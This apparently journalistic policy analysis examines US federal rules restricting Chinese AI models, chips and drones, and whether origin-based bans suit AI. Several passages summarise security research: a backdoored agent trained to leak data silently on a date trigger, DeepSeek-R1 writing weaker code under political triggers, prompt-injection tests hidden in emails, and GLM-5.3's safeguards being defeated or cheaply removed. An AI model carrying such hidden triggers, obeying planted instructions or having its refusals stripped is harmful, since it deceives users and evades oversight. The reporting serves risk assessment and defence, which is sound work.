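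The order reaches contractors through the FAR. According to the 2020 Federal Register notice that introduced the rules for FASCSA orders, an order affects non-federal systems only so far as it applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor. The standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars a contractor from supplying products that an applicable order covers, or using them "as part of its performance of the contract", according to PilieroMazza's law firm guide *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The chair company could therefore keep using DeepSeek for its retail advertisements under this order too.

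DeepSeek is the only AI developer the order names. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models on a vast scale to train their own. The order does not cite that accusation, and it covers the other five companies' products only if they are built on DeepSeek's. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security".

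### Proposals for a wider ban

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace this company-by-company approach with a list. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in June 2025, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced a companion bill. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would compile and update a public list of AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI except for purposes such as research, counterterrorism and mission-critical needs. A company could get off the list by showing that no foreign adversary controls or influences it.

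The bill would cover far more models than Order 2026-01, but it is aimed at agencies. It has no equivalent of Part B.

Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, took the opposite approach in 2025 with the Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act, which would bar all federal contractors from using DeepSeek to carry out federal contracts. Section 1532 has since done this for defense contracts, and Order 2026-01 does it for civilian contracts that contain the FAR clause. The bill would still put the rule for civilian contractors into statute, so a later Homeland Security secretary could not withdraw it. Neither this bill nor the No Adversarial AI Act has become law.

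In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees went further in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring such models from federal contract work and from sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The first recommendation would extend the approach of Section 1532 to other Chinese developers. The second could bind utilities and other private operators that sell nothing to the government, which even Part B does not do. Neither is binding unless Congress or an agency acts.

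New restrictions are most likely to come through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reports that AI and supply chains are prominent among the China proposals in both versions. The two chambers had not produced a final text by early December, so Section 1532 remains the law for the Pentagon.

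### The GSA's contract clause

GSA first proposed a far broader restriction. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. It would have prohibited the use of any foreign AI system, whether French or Chinese, in performing GSA contracts, including components that non-US entities made or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned that this would include foreign open-source models inside other products.

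After two rounds of comments, GSA issued a much narrower clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, like the new FAR Part 40. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies only when the government is buying AI. It does not cover AI that contractors use internally, unless they deliver it to the government or give the government access to it, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. GSA thus chose not to follow Part B on contractors' internal use. A formal rulemaking will follow, but GSA has not said when.

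The final clause sets requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control without naming any companies. It treats three types of open AI differently. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives the definitions. A "fully open model" has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets available for public inspection. An "open-weight model" has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. An "open-LLM component" is open-source software that anyone may use, change and redistribute.

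Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control requirements on to their suppliers for fully open models or open-source components. Will notes that this exemption does not cover open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but not their full training data, so their main models would not qualify as fully open.

### Chips

Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 closely follows Section 889. From December 23, 2027, it bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that contain chips from three Chinese companies: Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, and the memory producers ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. Officials can add other companies with ties to the government of China or certain other countries.

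The ban applies to what the government buys, so contractors can keep using the chips in their own offices, and nobody has to remove chips already installed. Agency heads can waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price. Congress allowed five years to comply, compared with one year for Part A of Section 889 and two for Part B. It also let contractors rely on their suppliers' certifications without an audit. The FAR Council proposed the contract rules in February 2026.

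Neither Section 889 nor Section 5949 mentions Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese AI chips. Section 889 covers all of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, but a processor for training AI in a data center is not obviously telecommunications equipment. Section 5949 fits better because it covers the chips SMIC makes, regardless of who designed them, and SMIC makes most current Ascend chips. Some earlier Ascend chips contain silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Section 5949 does not name Huawei, so it would not cover those chips unless officials added Huawei to the list.

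A federal agency is unlikely to buy an Ascend processor directly, but it might buy an online AI service from a company that runs its models on Ascend processors. Section 5949 could apply to that purchase because it covers services as well as products. However, the agency would need to know which chips were in someone else's data center.

### Drones and robots

Restrictions on drones, like those on Hikvision's cameras, began with federal purchases and later extended to the whole market. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars agencies from buying drones, whether or not they use AI, from manufacturers with specified ties to China. Since December 2025 it has also barred agencies from flying these drones and barred recipients of federal money from spending it on them, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The act does not name DJI, the Chinese company that dominates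 the market, but its definition covers the company.

On December 22, 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List. Congress had asked only for a security review of two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel, which would both be listed automatically if no agency finished the review within a year. The listing keeps new foreign models off the market, but shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved, and owners can keep flying them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted, until the start of 2027, drones that the Pentagon had cleared for its own use and drones with enough American content.

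Legislation on robots is at an earlier stage. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, introduced the American Security Robotics Act in 2026. It would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from companies tied to China or other foreign adversaries. Like Part A, it would not restrict private purchases, so a warehouse or university could still use its own money to buy a robot from Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker.

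## Does a ban designed for equipment work for AI models?

*Beijing's AI Playbook* makes the fullest argument for treating Chinese AI like Huawei equipment. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, released the report in November 2026. They argue that cheap foreign technology spreads because it works well enough, and that Washington reacts only once removing it has become expensive. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the companies' equipment, and Congress later had to fund the $5 billion rip and replace program. The chairmen see the same pattern in Chinese drones and now in AI models.

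IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the lawmakers' main evidence, which comes from documents and briefings that three American companies gave them. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

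The chairmen also found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That share shows wide interest, but many people download a model only to try it, so it doesn't measure how many businesses depend on the models.

### The cost of removal

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could replace Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately. Rural carriers, by contrast, had to replace physical equipment across their networks and waited years for the money. The three case studies therefore give little reason to expect that replacing models companies know they have would cost billions of dollars.

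The chairmen reply that companies may not know they are using a Chinese model, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". They also argue that dependence grows over time. Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, so after a cutoff it would lose future upgrades but could still run its service.

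### Data sent to China

In their April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the chairmen cited the risk to "sensitive prompts" and metadata, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. By November, IANS reports, they accepted that hosting a Chinese model on American servers makes user data much less likely to reach China. Hosting the model locally also removes most of the risks that Homeland Security cited against DeepSeek, but not malware or other vulnerabilities in the model itself.

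That risk can include leaking data if the model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as web search or email on its own. *SilentCall* (2026) describes training an open-weight agent on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the poisoned copy of each pair, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call that sent data out. After training, the agent gave users the same visible answer whether or not the date had triggered the leak.

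The researchers planted this trigger themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one. It does show that hosting a model in the US is not enough if an agent can freely contact outside servers. An operator can block unapproved connections, which would be a sensible precaution with an open-weight model from any country.

### Hidden behavior

The best-documented example of a Chinese model behaving differently under particular conditions is in the security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, adding irrelevant details about who the code was for, and sent it 30,250 prompts in all. Another AI model graded the results, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

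DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time without the extra details in the prompt, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers ran the downloaded model directly, so moving it to American servers would not remove the effect. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. They suggested that political training had taught it negative associations with certain groups and places, which then affected unrelated work.

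The study is a good reason to test a model before using it to write software. It is weaker evidence of a threat to the federal government, because it covered a model from January 2025 and because the worst triggers, such as Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, rarely come up in ordinary contract work.

Newer Chinese models still treat political topics differently from harmless ones. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests about harmless topics but only 18 percent of those about the China-critical claims. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, compliance was 64 percentage points lower on the China-critical claims, partly because the company's online interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts. That filter would not come with the downloaded weights.

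A model's answers can also vary with where it is hosted and the language used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found another Moonshot model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Such a slant would matter far more to an analyst studying Taiwan than to someone resetting passwords.

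Government security tests have also produced mixed results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded a model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and ran it on their own cloud servers. They hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to test whether they could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than closed American models. A ban based only on origin would treat it the same as less secure Chinese models.

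CAISI did not search for hidden triggers in its assessment, and existing tools cannot rule them out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produce a fixed output. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

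Supporters of a ban can fairly respond that this uncertainty is the reason to have one. The chairmen warn that Chinese models' behavior "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". An American or French model could also contain a hidden trigger, but its developer is not subject to Chinese law. Whether that difference justifies a ban depends on what the model will do. The case for a ban is strong for an agent with access to military files but weak for a tool that summarizes public comments.

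### Tracing a renamed model

Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the base model. A purchasing rule therefore has to cover derivative models, and contractors need a way to recognize them.

Suppose a federal contractor runs its help desk on a model it bought from a small American software firm. The firm further trained one of DeepSeek's open-weight models and renamed it. The model runs on servers in Virginia and sends nothing to China. The table shows which rules would probably apply, assuming that "Part A" and "Part B" are new rules modeled on Section 889's but covering DeepSeek's AI instead of equipment.

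| Rule | Help desk serves a federal agency | Help desk serves only retail customers |
|---|---|---|
| Worded like Part A | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Worded like Part B | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Section 1532 | Uncertain, and only on a defense contract | Not covered |
| Order 2026-01 | Probably covered, on a civilian contract with the FAR clause | Not covered |

The help desk cannot work without the model, so the model would easily count as an essential component under Part A or Part B. It is unclear whether DeepSeek "produced" a model that another company retrained. The definition proposed for the FAR in June 2026 makes that reading more likely, because it includes products that a listed company designed or developed. Only the rule modeled on Part B would cover the retail help desk, because it alone applies to what a contractor uses outside its government work.

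Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's AI and any "successor" AI. "Successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's next model, rather than another company's adaptation of an old one. The Pentagon could still argue that such an adaptation contains DeepSeek's AI, since it began with DeepSeek's parameters.

Order 2026-01 fits the example better because it mentions third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". However, that phrase appears only in the instruction to remove products from agency systems, and this help desk runs on the contractor's servers. The contractor could argue that the order does not apply, but would be taking a considerable risk.

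All of these answers depend on someone knowing where the model came from. If the contractor's records name only the American software firm, Part B's "reasonable inquiry" standard would let the contractor declare in good faith that it does not use DeepSeek's AI.

The chairmen propose to close this gap with an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product and their origins, and a standard for recording where models come from. In the example, the software firm would have to disclose the DeepSeek base model, so the contractor would have that information in its own records. If a seller lied, prosecutors could also use its false written statement.

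The list would still depend on sellers' honesty and knowledge. GSA's auditors found banned items on contracts whose holders had all declared that they sold none, even though most of the items were products with a manufacturer and a part number. Technical checks may help. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing models' internal workings. The method identified a feature associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But a shared trait does not prove ancestry, and further training might weaken the trait.

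It is also hard to decide which models count as Chinese. CrowdStrike's study included a version of the American company Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This model often showed stronger political effects than R1 itself, yet a bill of materials that listed only the base model would identify it as American. Requiring developers to list every model whose outputs were used in training would provide more information, but many could not do so accurately.

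### American alternatives and distillation

A ban burdens buyers less when they have a good substitute. The chairmen acknowledge that American developers do not yet offer an open-weight model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility as Chinese models. The best American model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

Chinese and American open-weight models are generally free to download, so companies that use Chinese ones save money largely by avoiding the fees for closed American models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Closed American models are still better. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A federal contractor can therefore usually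 find an American model that is good enough, but it may have to pay more or give up running the model on its own computers.

American open-weight models can attract users too. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had in its first month. But both models are older, and the ranking the chairmen cite suggests that American developers have not kept up since.

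US agencies say Chinese developers caught up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting "billions of tokens", or fragments of text, from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The chairmen add that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do this.

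If the accusation is correct, American developers have a serious complaint, but that does not show that the resulting models endanger their users. A purchasing ban is also a weak penalty for distillation. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so those developers would lose little revenue if companies like these switched to other models.

### Attackers who download the models

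A purchasing rule has no effect on criminals or foreign intelligence services, which can download the same models as everyone else. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker behind a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The threat has grown quickly. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the Kimi result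 as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat.

Later tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 make that view harder to defend. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools by itself and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

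Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control access to them. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work. Critics told them that such protections are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model. The House chairmen put the cost of removing most of its refusals at about $4,400. Fasano and colleagues agree with Z.ai that defenders can benefit from the model. But a ban on federal use would deny it to the government's own defenders without keeping it from attackers.

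### Effects on private companies

American companies may legally use Chinese models. Two executives, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy, have promoted them as a way to cut costs, according to a CNBC story quoted by Slashdot.

Federal rules may still change what private companies choose. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the DeepSeek order to influence software firms and cloud providers. A software company that sells to both agencies and private customers may drop DeepSeek rather than maintain two versions of its product. The camera ban suggests this influence has limits, since many state and local bodies kept buying Hikvision and Dahua products that federal agencies could not.

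Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, doubts that companies will act on security warnings voluntarily. He argues in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies and utilities will ignore safety for lower upfront costs, and that Beijing exploits this with state money and policy. China's government rejects the security rationale. After the DeepSeek order became public, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "politicizing technology and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests, according to Bot Mutiny.

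### Alternatives to a ban by origin

Congress could make Chinese models less attractive without banning them. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In addition to their proposed restrictions, the House chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Better American models would appeal to companies that purchasing rules don't cover, but building them takes time and money.

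Agencies could also test every model before they use it, whatever its origin. CAISI already has an agreement with GSA to support AI evaluation. Testing would catch insecure code from an American model as well as a Chinese one, and it would cover a renamed derivative even if nobody knew what it was based on. But a clean result cannot prove that a model has no hidden trigger. Testing can also lag behind releases, because developers put out new versions frequently. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came about three weeks after the model's release.

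A third option is to restrict sensitive uses. An agency could bar models it cannot adequately vet from writing code for power plants or handling confidential files, while allowing them to summarize public documents on a server with no outside connections. The chairmen's proposal for critical infrastructure is partly based on use, because it would bar Chinese models only from high-risk functions. A rule based on use requires officials to judge each system, which is slower than checking a supplier's name against a list, but it would also cover unsafe models from unlisted developers.
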